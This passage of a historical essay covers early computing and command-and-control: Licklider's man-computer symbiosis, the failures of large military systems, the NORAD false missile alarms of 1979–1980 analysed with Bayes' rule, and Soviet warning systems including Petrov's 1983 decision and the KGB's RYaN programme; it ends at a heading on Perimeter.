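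Such a program could help a commander by producing a sequence of orders with no step forgotten and a reason for each one. It could also plan a convoy or a repair if someone supplied a different table. But it could not detect a crater in the runway or recognize that the "intruder" was an airliner. Given the wrong label, it would plan the airliner's interception just as correctly. The table above also leaves out time and an enemy who makes plans of his own. Simon acknowledged that means-ends analysis generally does not guarantee success, and that the General Problem Solver tended to go deeper into one subgoal after another until the top levels of the program could not regain control.

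### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider was a psychologist who studied hearing and had joined MIT's air-defence study at the start of the 1950s. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said the study needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists". He then helped to set up a group at Lincoln Laboratory to study how to present information to operators, where he came across digital computers.

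In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours putting six sets of results into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that a machine could do most of the work and leave the thinking to people. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. They could also make simple evaluations of proposed courses of action where there was enough data for statistical analysis.

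The computers of 1960 could not do this, because most people had to use them by appointment. Licklider imagined directing a battle that way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. The answer, printed on a sheet of paper 20 feet long, is only a tactic that still needs to be simulated, and by then the battle is over. The delay came from having to specify the whole problem before the machine could start, so a faster processor would have made almost no difference.

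Licklider was also unhappy with the systems that did work in real time. In large computer-centred control systems, he wrote, the operators were mainly responsible for "functions that it proved infeasible to automate". He therefore saw semi-automatic systems as failed automatic ones, in which people were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. This is a little unfair to SAGE, whose designers had also wanted officers for their tactical judgement. But it is still a good warning about design method, because a job made up of whatever the engineers could not automate may not be one that anyone can do well.

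He firmly reserved very improbable situations for people to handle. Each may be too unlikely to be worth a programmer's time, but their combined probability is often "much too large to neglect". If a system can meet 1,000 such situations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on a given day, one will arise about every ten days. But the RAND crews had become good at their work through practice and knowledge of results, and people get little of either with rare events. Simulation can help, but only with the rare events that someone has thought of, and a programmer could have prepared the computer for those too.

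Licklider thought the partnership would be temporary. He expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and thought the General Problem Solver might remove some of the limits on existing programs, but so far work on programs that pursued goals had produced only "demonstration in principle". He cited an Air Force study group, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. (This was probably the Air Force's summer study at Woods Hole in 1957 and 1958; the encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists it among the studies he took part in.) That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, he wrote, though the 15 might be "10 or 500".

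He thought that military commanders would need it sooner than company presidents, who usually had time for a briefing. He considered it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. He even saw a case for computers that understood speech, since commanders could hardly leave their work to learn to type.

### The Pentagon's office for command and control

In June 1961 the Pentagon told its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to work on command and control. In November a study for the agency reported that people commonly overestimated what computers could already do in this field, and that a commander's staff would have to remain the main processors of information. In 1962 ARPA founded what became its Information Processing Techniques Office and made Licklider its first director.

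He spent much of the money on time-sharing, in which one computer switches so quickly between many users that each can work with it directly. Eight of the first nine organisations he funded were involved in it. Four also received money for artificial intelligence, among them Newell's group in Pittsburgh and the System Development Corporation, which had grown out of the RAND experiments.

It was an odd programme for an office with that mission, because the 1961 study had not mentioned time-sharing and the early time-shared machines were bad at the graphical displays that command centres needed. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016), Licklider said that he had gone to Washington to promote interactive computing, and that computers were then so expensive that people had to share them. He argued at the time that the armed forces would benefit from whatever the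 researchers learned, but he avoided promising an automated command system any time soon. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded him in 1964, expected that in the distant future computers would sense and act on the world directly, and interest in partnerships between people and computers would fade. ARPA made no large-scale attempt to build artificial intelligence for battle management until the 1980s.

### Systems designed whole

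Meanwhile, the armed forces were buying command systems on a much larger scale. The most ambitious was the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which was meant to connect American command centres around the world. Earnest, the SAGE engineer, left the WWMCCS project in 1965, partly because of what he called its "total system" approach. In 1990 he argued that this approach had wasted billions of dollars and that the Pentagon was still following it.

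Earnest's argument concerns systems that gather information, help people analyse it and pass on decisions. Many of their tasks turn out not to suit a computer, and the only way to find out which is to try them. Earnest would therefore automate a few low-level tasks, test and improve them, drop the failures, and only then connect those that worked. Each step up usually means redesigning part of the existing system, but he thought that doing this several times was still much quicker than building everything at once, because a complete system takes so long to stabilise that the requirements change before anyone can use it.

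Earnest's best example is 438L, an intelligence database that IBM built in the early 1960s for the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force. It used a large computer with about 30 tape drives. Clerks punched each report onto cards, checked it, corrected it and checked it again. Earnest recalled in a 1999 message, quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, that the data was about three days old by the time it reached the computer, and much of it was useful for only a few hours. The sergeant on duty usually already had the answer from paper summaries and a grease-pencil board.

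After several months the staff discovered that nobody was querying the computer. Senior officers ordered each duty officer to submit at least two queries per shift. Some months later Earnest's group counted the queries and found exactly two for every shift.

This is good evidence that the database was useless, but weaker evidence for Earnest's explanation, because a small system that took three days to absorb a report would also have failed. The designers automated the storage of information without comparing how long it took with the time available, which is the mistake in Licklider's imaginary battle. Earnest also blamed the incentives. At the monthly reviews, officers checked that managers had spent their budgets but almost never discussed technical matters, and contractors could profit from failure.

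Earnest claimed that none of the dozens of Air Force command projects he knew of from the early 1960s worked as well as the manual methods they replaced. An engineer who had worked on surveillance satellites replied that their control systems had worked well, and Earnest conceded that he knew little about those. He also accepted that SAGE had needed a top-down design, because nothing like it existed to build on. His essays contain no example from WWMCCS as detailed as the one from Strategic Air Command, so they offer only a well-placed critic's judgement of WWMCCS.

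Licklider came to a similar view from his experience of time-sharing. He told Pelkey that IBM's large system had run into endless software trouble and found perhaps two buyers, while one about a tenth of its size sold in the dozens. The smallest and least ambitious system usually won such contests, he said, because it was the only one that anybody finished and debugged. Neither was a command system, however. A university can put up with a computer that its programmers rebuild every year or two, but a missile-warning network has to keep working while engineers change it, and its separately built parts have to produce consistent reports.

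## American missile warning and its false alarms, 1960–1985

The American missile-warning network was centred on the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. From 1972, NORAD's computers combined data from the warning satellites and radars and sent it to the other command posts. Several times between 1960 and 1980, American warning systems falsely reported a Soviet attack.

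### How many minutes a president has

A land-based missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the alarms. A missile from a submarine near the coast would take less. The president would have only part of that time to decide, because sensors must first detect the missiles, officers must judge whether the detection is real, and the order must reach the launch crews while they can still act on it.

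| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Until a radar confirms the attack | −15 | −4 |
| Assessment and conference | −6 | −6 |
| Sending the order and launching | −4 | −4 |
| Left for the president | 5 | None (4 minutes short) |

In this budget, the flight time of the submarine-launched missile, its detection time and the four minutes for launching are assumptions. The 15 minutes of radar warning for land-based missiles comes from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an annotated collection of declassified documents. The six minutes is about how long officers took to dismiss the false attack of November 1979. The result for land-based missiles agrees with the estimate of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who believed a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

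If the conference began on a satellite's report two minutes after launch, instead of waiting for radar, the president would have 18 minutes rather than 5, but would be relying on one kind of sensor. Even this earlier start would not allow enough time against a submarine-launched missile. Hart and Goldwater expected such missiles to destroy many of the sensors and command posts on the ground, leaving the country dependent mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time.

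Launch on warning is a response to this shortage of time. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a president who waits for the first explosions may lose them. Launching on sensor evidence avoids that risk, but the missiles cannot be called back if the evidence is wrong. Bombers can turn round, so Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran both the bombers and the land-based missiles, readied its bomber crews on much weaker evidence than a president would need for a launch. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear-weapons analyst Bruce Blair, who argued that planners reduced the protection against mistaken launches in the late 1970s when they made "launch under attack" a standard option, because this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

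### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of conference

Heat-detecting satellites were expected to report a launch first, and radars to confirm it. The Pave Paws radars were expected to detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, England and Alaska, to detect land-based missiles several minutes later.

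Four command posts received this information: NORAD, SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which forwarded its analysis. SAC officers could therefore check NORAD's analysis against direct satellite and radar data if missiles were launched from submarines, but only against satellite data if the missiles were land-based.

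Other sources of heat, in the atmosphere and on the ground, can look like a missile to a satellite. If engineers made the satellites less sensitive they might miss a launch, so officers had to sort out many harmless detections by telephone. They did this in three stages. Duty officers held a missile display conference, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

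| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus considered a possible threat about twice a week, and moved about one in 37 to the second stage. The routine conferences all followed a real physical detection or a change to the sensors. Faults in computers and communications were a separate problem, and nobody kept a record of them before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Yet Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter of only seven false alarms since 1960, so most such faults had probably never been counted.

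### Alarms from real objects

In October 1960 the new BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive records that people quickly understood the report to be false, but it doesn't give a timeline, describe any repair or identify the evidence that settled the question. The system probably miscalculated the moon's distance. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo with a recent pulse, it calculates a much shorter distance, one that fits a missile.

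The threat assessment conference of 3 October 1979, like the alarm at Thule, followed a real radar echo. One of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. General William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the call and described it to him that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Odom wrote that the rules required the Pentagon duty officer to raise the alarm to the next level. The officer considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that its confidence was high while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Air Force later replaced the radar with a Pave Paws.

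Delay helped expose this error. The officer could risk waiting because one missile heading for the sea would do little damage and nothing else suggested a war.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack. According to the National Security Archive, they showed 1,400 missiles at one point. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It appeared at more than one site, so it did not look like a local fault.

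Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on for him to read in *NORAD False Alarm*. The duty officer in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match the direct reports from the sensors, and NORAD's staff began to notice at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no missiles, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD's assessment came after eight.

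Meanwhile, ten American and Canadian fighters took off from three bases. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised their alert or activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown gave his account much closer to the event, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

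The accounts also disagree about the cause. Newspapers at the time, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software, using a simulated world war on an off-line backup system. The National Security Archive, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, rejects the story of the wrong tape and says staff were running simulation software to test NORAD's computers when the software's output was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and was unsure in March 1980 whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault. The accounts do agree that test data reached the operational system through some connection to the test system.

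Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main one without coordination and warning, but test data entered the warning system again within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases. On 5 March, the computer of a Pave Paws radar under test matched a simulated target to a real one and sent it to NORAD. On 6 March, an operator in Australia who had been given wrong instructions put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as real. No forces reacted in either case. The organisers of the second test had warned everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open, so the participants immediately knew what had happened.

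The lasting fix was a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

### A faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a circuit that prepared the messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

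The timeline below draws on the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter about Hart and Goldwater, and Budura's NORAD talking paper (1980) in *3/6 June False Indications*. The first false display appeared at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later many more, soon reaching 200. SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
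| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Soon after | The screen clears, and the crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. The screen soon shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have "already impacted" |
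| 24 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force officers told the senators' staff that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers from one another. NORAD's own screen showed no attack, because its data bypassed the faulty circuit. This helped NORAD's staff to reject the alarm, but it also meant that they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

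The alert nevertheless continued for half an hour, and the Pentagon moved to a more serious conference after the officers had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called this conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also set off other procedures, including the takeoff of the Pacific command aircraft, although by the senators' account NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. In Washington, the president's command aircraft had taxied into position on the first warning and held there, according to the White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

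NORAD then tried to find the fault by returning its computers to the configuration of 3 June. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. A program that NORAD had added to catch such errors failed to stop them. Two minutes later, SAC's crews were again on their way to start engines, and the duty officers were in conference. After three and a half minutes, NORAD declared that there was no attack, and the conference ended half a minute later. SAC continued its own alert until the 17th minute.

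Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. A decimal digit takes four binary digits (bits), so one wrong bit can turn 0 (0000) into 2 (0010). A single wrong bit explains most of the numbers, but not the 6 missiles on the Pentagon's screen or the 9,000 that the alternate centre's screen had shown for a few seconds on 28 May, because 6 (0110) and 9 (1001) each require two wrong bits. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. The computer experts whom the Pentagon consulted thought the chip was probably the cause, but they were not certain.

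The more important repairs did not require knowing which chip had failed. NORAD switched for some months to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of everything they sent out. Engineers also added an error check in which the sender calculates a short number from each message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. The command posts kept a voice line permanently open, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

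### Which night Brzezinski was woken

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who was on the White House staff at the time and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning and woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to check that SAC was launching its bombers. Odom called again to say the number had risen to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

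The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this incident to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits the November alarm. The numbers, with their growing strings of 2s, fit June better, and a later posting by the Archive quotes Odom as having monitored the conference call that night. It seems more likely that the incident happened in June and that Gates or Brzezinski attributed it to the wrong cause years later.

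### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined NORAD's computer system in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. The Air Force had planned to have it ready in 1976 but now expected it in November 1981.

The auditors blamed the delay on divided management and unsuitable computers. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also required NORAD to use the standard computers of the World Wide Military Command and Control System, which were not designed for real-time work. NORAD's programmers spent nearly $3 million a year getting the standard software to work, and NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

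It would be easy to blame the false alarms on the same machines, but the auditors did not. They attributed the alarms to faulty operating procedures and to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater had wanted to exempt missile warning from the ordinary rules for buying computers. The GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the alarms or the delays, and thought an exemption unwarranted. (The auditors also list 6 June as a threat assessment conference. The senators do not, and a memorandum written that day, The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level.)

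The repairs reduced the danger from particular faults, but the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false events were still occurring. It also found that NORAD still lacked an uninterruptible power supply and that its computers processed data differently from those of other commands.

### How much one alarm proves

An officer who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that an attack has begun. The answer depends on the sensor and also on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. If the sensor rarely misses an attack, and attacks are rare, the rule is approximately:

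chance that the alarm is real = chance of attack ÷ (chance of attack + chance of false alarm)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning system gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. In calm times, the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million such hours there will be one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being real, or about 0.1%. In a severe crisis, the hourly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 such hours there will be ten real alarms and one false one, so an alarm from the same equipment, with the same display, has a 10 in 11 chance of being real, or about 91%.

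If a second sensor of a different kind has the same rate of false alarms and is independent of the first, both will give a false alarm in the same hour once in 100 million hours. When both give an alarm in calm times, the chance of a real attack rises from 0.1% to 91%.

The value of the second sensor depends almost entirely on its false alarms being independent of the first's. Suppose that one false alarm in every 100 comes from a computer or link that both sensors share, so both appear to report an attack. Double false alarms then occur about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million, and the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one falls from 91% to 9%. The second sensor's agreement now multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 100 instead of 10,000, although each sensor gives false alarms no more often than before.

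| What the officer sees | Chance of attack in calm | Chance of attack in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 91% | 99.999% |
| Two sensors agree but may share a fault | 9% | 99.9% |
| First sensor gives an alarm, second is silent | 0.001% | 9% |

The last row gives the chance of attack when the second sensor detects nothing, assuming it misses one real attack in 100. This is closest to what officers faced in 1979 and 1980, when the display showed missiles and the sensors did not. In calm times, the second sensor's silence almost rules out an attack. In a crisis, the chance of attack is still 9%, which few commanders would ignore. A third independent sensor that also detected nothing would reduce it to about 0.1%.

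In November 1979 several command posts saw the same false attack because they all displayed data from the same source. The direct lines from the sensors were unaffected by the fault and exposed it. The faulty chip in June 1980 was also on a shared path, but it changed digits at random. If it had put the same plausible number on every screen, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt.

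### Human judgement or calm politics

Brown (1980) put the official view most plainly in *False Missile Alerts*. He assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had corrected the machine, and denied that the country had been close to nuclear war.

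The record supports them on several points. Officers at three command posts found the discrepancies of November 1979 within about a minute. The reasons they gave for their judgement in June 1980 were all technical, and none relied on the Soviet Union having no motive to attack. Even in a crisis, the satellites would still have detected no launch. The National Security Archive also mentions false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which did not lead to war either, although that was before launch under attack became a standard option.

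But the claim that people always caught the errors rests on few cases, almost all from times when an attack was improbable. The alarms of June 1980 came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad, but American and Soviet forces were not confronting each other. Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, because nervous officers might have launched bombers or done more. As the Bayes example shows, they could have reacted this way without being careless, since it is correct to treat an alarm as nearly worthless in calm times but take it seriously in a crisis. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted in 1983 that an attack would consist of only five missiles, was also reasoning correctly.

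People's actions in June 1980 were also less reassuring than their conclusions. SAC's crews started their engines on 6 June although everyone concerned had known for three days that the equipment was producing false attacks. Brown defended this as a consequence of keeping bombers on the ground instead of permanently in the air, which meant they had to be ready to leave at any warning, however doubtful. Taken alone, the precaution required little and was reversible, but in a crisis Soviet officers might have detected it and taken precautions of their own. When reporters asked a Pentagon official whether such a chain reaction was possible, the official could only hope that the Soviet Union's safeguards were as good as America's. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

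Repeated false alarms could also make officers too slow to believe a real warning, a danger that Brown raised with Carter on 7 June. Most people feared the opposite error, that officers would believe a false warning.

On balance, the independent sensors mattered more than either explanation suggests. Officers could overrule the display because they had another source to consult. Because there was no crisis, they also had time to consult it and little reason to fear the delay. Better chips would not provide either of those in a crisis. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom compared SAC's war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which leaders could not reverse once the plans were under way. He recommended investigating the computers, but he also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that a president would not have to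 respond in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

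## Soviet systems for warning and automatic retaliation, 1979–1991

Soviet leaders had as little time to respond to an attack as American ones, and in the late 1970s they came to expect even less. NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a short flight from Soviet command posts. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Three Soviet systems addressed different parts of this problem. The Oko satellites detected missile launches, the KGB's RYaN programme looked for signs that the West was preparing an attack, and Perimeter could pass on a launch order after the leaders were dead.

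### Why Oko watched America from the side

The sensors on the Oko satellites could detect a burning rocket motor against black space, but not against the Earth. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the satellites therefore viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, past the edge of the planet. They could see a missile only once it had risen above that edge.

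The satellite's sensor can detect a missile's flame only against the dark background of space, so its line of sight must continue past the missile without hitting the Earth. For a missile about 140 kilometres up with its motor about to burn out, the satellite must be less than about 12 degrees above the horizontal, as seen from the missile.

Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow orbit, at heights between 600 and 39,700 kilometres. It was in the right position for about six hours a day, so continuous cover took at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly to reduce the chance that sunlight would blind every satellite in position at once. The military put Oko on full duty with seven satellites in 1982 and did not reach nine until 1987. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and several blew themselves up after losing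 contact with the ground.

Podvig doubts that poor sensors fully explain the sideways view. The planners wanted warning of a large attack by land-based missiles. They deliberately left out submarine-launched missiles, which they did not think could destroy the Soviet strategic forces alone. A geostationary satellite looking straight down on the United States would also have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory.

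The sideways view made sunlight a particular problem. The sun can appear close to the edge of the Earth, almost in the telescope's line of sight, and high clouds there can reflect sunlight into the sensor. This produces a bright patch where only a missile should stand out against the dark background. Podvig reports that investigators later blamed the September 1983 false alarm on software that could not handle reflected sunlight. Hendrickx's *EKS*, a history of the satellites, attributes it to light from the setting sun.

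### What Petrov prevented

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Oko's control station near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) repeats his account that a red button pulsed and the word "Start" flashed in front of him. His orders were to report the warning to his superiors, who would pass it up to the country's leader. Petrov judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack.

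Petrov gave three reasons for doubting the warning, according to RFE/RL. An American attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says that the number of missiles mattered most to him. This was a good reason, because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and missiles that took half an hour to arrive were a poor choice for killing its leaders by surprise. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence at first, because the radars could not have detected real missiles until the missiles were well on their way. According to the National Security Archive, Petrov told The Washington Post that he relaxed only after the supposed missiles should have landed.

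Petrov's decision mattered, but several other steps stood between the alarm and a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes them:

1. The satellite centre sends its warning to the air-defence command post and the General Staff. If the number of launches passes a certain minimum, the warning may go up automatically, without anyone confirming it.
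2. Duty officers there assess it again, using the satellite images among other information. Terminals show the most senior officers the size of the attack and where the warheads should land.
3. The leader may issue a "preliminary command", which connects the links that would carry a launch order but launches nothing.
4. The early-warning radars confirm the attack. Only after this formal "missile attack" signal can the leader issue a launch order.

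The fourth step also limited the leader's ability to strike first. With no attack to detect, he and the defence minister would both have to order officers at the General Staff to generate the signal by hand. The chapter does not date these arrangements, so some may be later than 1983.

Petrov said that an automatic alert had already gone to the General Staff because the system had reported five missiles, so he was not the only person who could have stopped the alarm. Officers there had the same reasons for doubt, and the radars would not have confirmed an attack. Hendrickx also thinks that someone higher up might well have called off the alarm. But if Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had to weigh a trained officer's word against their doubts. Relations with the United States were very bad, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people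 aboard, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was ill. Petrov probably spared the leadership a few very dangerous minutes, but the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

### RYaN and the search for signs of war

A satellite can warn of an attack only after it has begun. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a programme to detect preparations for an attack. It was named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest evidence comes from East German files, which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published with commentaries in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

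The KGB's catalogue listed 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Some were sensible: officers watched the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war and looked for changes in military communications. They also looked for activity in the White House car park, full blood banks, the mass slaughter of cattle, and unusual handling of important documents at the US National Archives. The KGB created 300 posts for the programme in 1984. By 1986 the East German service claimed to cover 226 of the indicators, "albeit in varying degrees".

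Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, explains in his commentary that the KGB turned to observable signs because it had no agent who could report an American decision to attack. Most of these signs also have innocent causes. Suppose, with invented percentages, that officers see each of the 292 indicators in 5% of ordinary months. They will report about 15 a month even though nobody is planning a war. If Moscow tells them to look harder and they report each one in 10% of months, the total doubles to about 29, although the West has done nothing different.

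Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, was alarmed by what they sent, and asked for more. Analysts made this worse by treating evidence of defence as evidence of aggression. The KGB and East German intelligence had good agents at NATO headquarters, who described a system for detecting a Soviet attack in time to defend against it. The two services decided that NATO could also use this system to launch an attack.

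American intelligence believed that the Soviets used a computer for part of the reasoning. A declassified report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped*, describes a KGB model called VRYAN with "over 40,000 weighted elements". The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* adds that the KGB created it in 1979 to estimate the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic data. Gordievsky mentioned a similar Defence Ministry model that scored the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of power between the two sides. Such a model multiplies each item by a weight someone has chosen and combines the results. It can compare thousands of items consistently, but if officers have exaggerated the reports, the score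 will be exaggerated too, and the score alone won't show which reports were responsible.

The East German files give little support to the board's claim that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare of the early 1980s. Fischer found no sign in them that the services had ranked the indicators or weighted them numerically, and he found references to software problems that the services apparently never solved. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, warned that Soviet computing plans tended not to materialise. The model may have been a separate project from the catalogue, but no Soviet records have come out that would settle this.

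Historians also disagree about how much alarm RYaN caused. The argument centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that during the exercise Moscow sent urgent telegrams that described a supposed alert at American bases and suggested the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Maloney (2016) describes one school that ranks the episode with the Cuban missile crisis and another that sees mostly a propaganda contest over the new missiles. No RYaN report from that month is available.

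Fischer once took the alarming cables at face value but now prefers a calmer reading. In May 1981 Andropov privately told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Wolf's officers thought the programme a waste of time. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, called it window dressing that produced regular reports that no country meant to attack in the next few days. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive finds the catalogue more rational than its reputation suggests, but notes that in August 1984 a KGB deputy director was worried about being deceived by false indicators. The files show quite clearly how the programme could inflate a threat, but not that a Soviet leader came close to acting on it. The programme's monthly reports continued until April 1989, and one report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack recorded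 NATO's plans to eliminate missiles.

### How Perimeter worked

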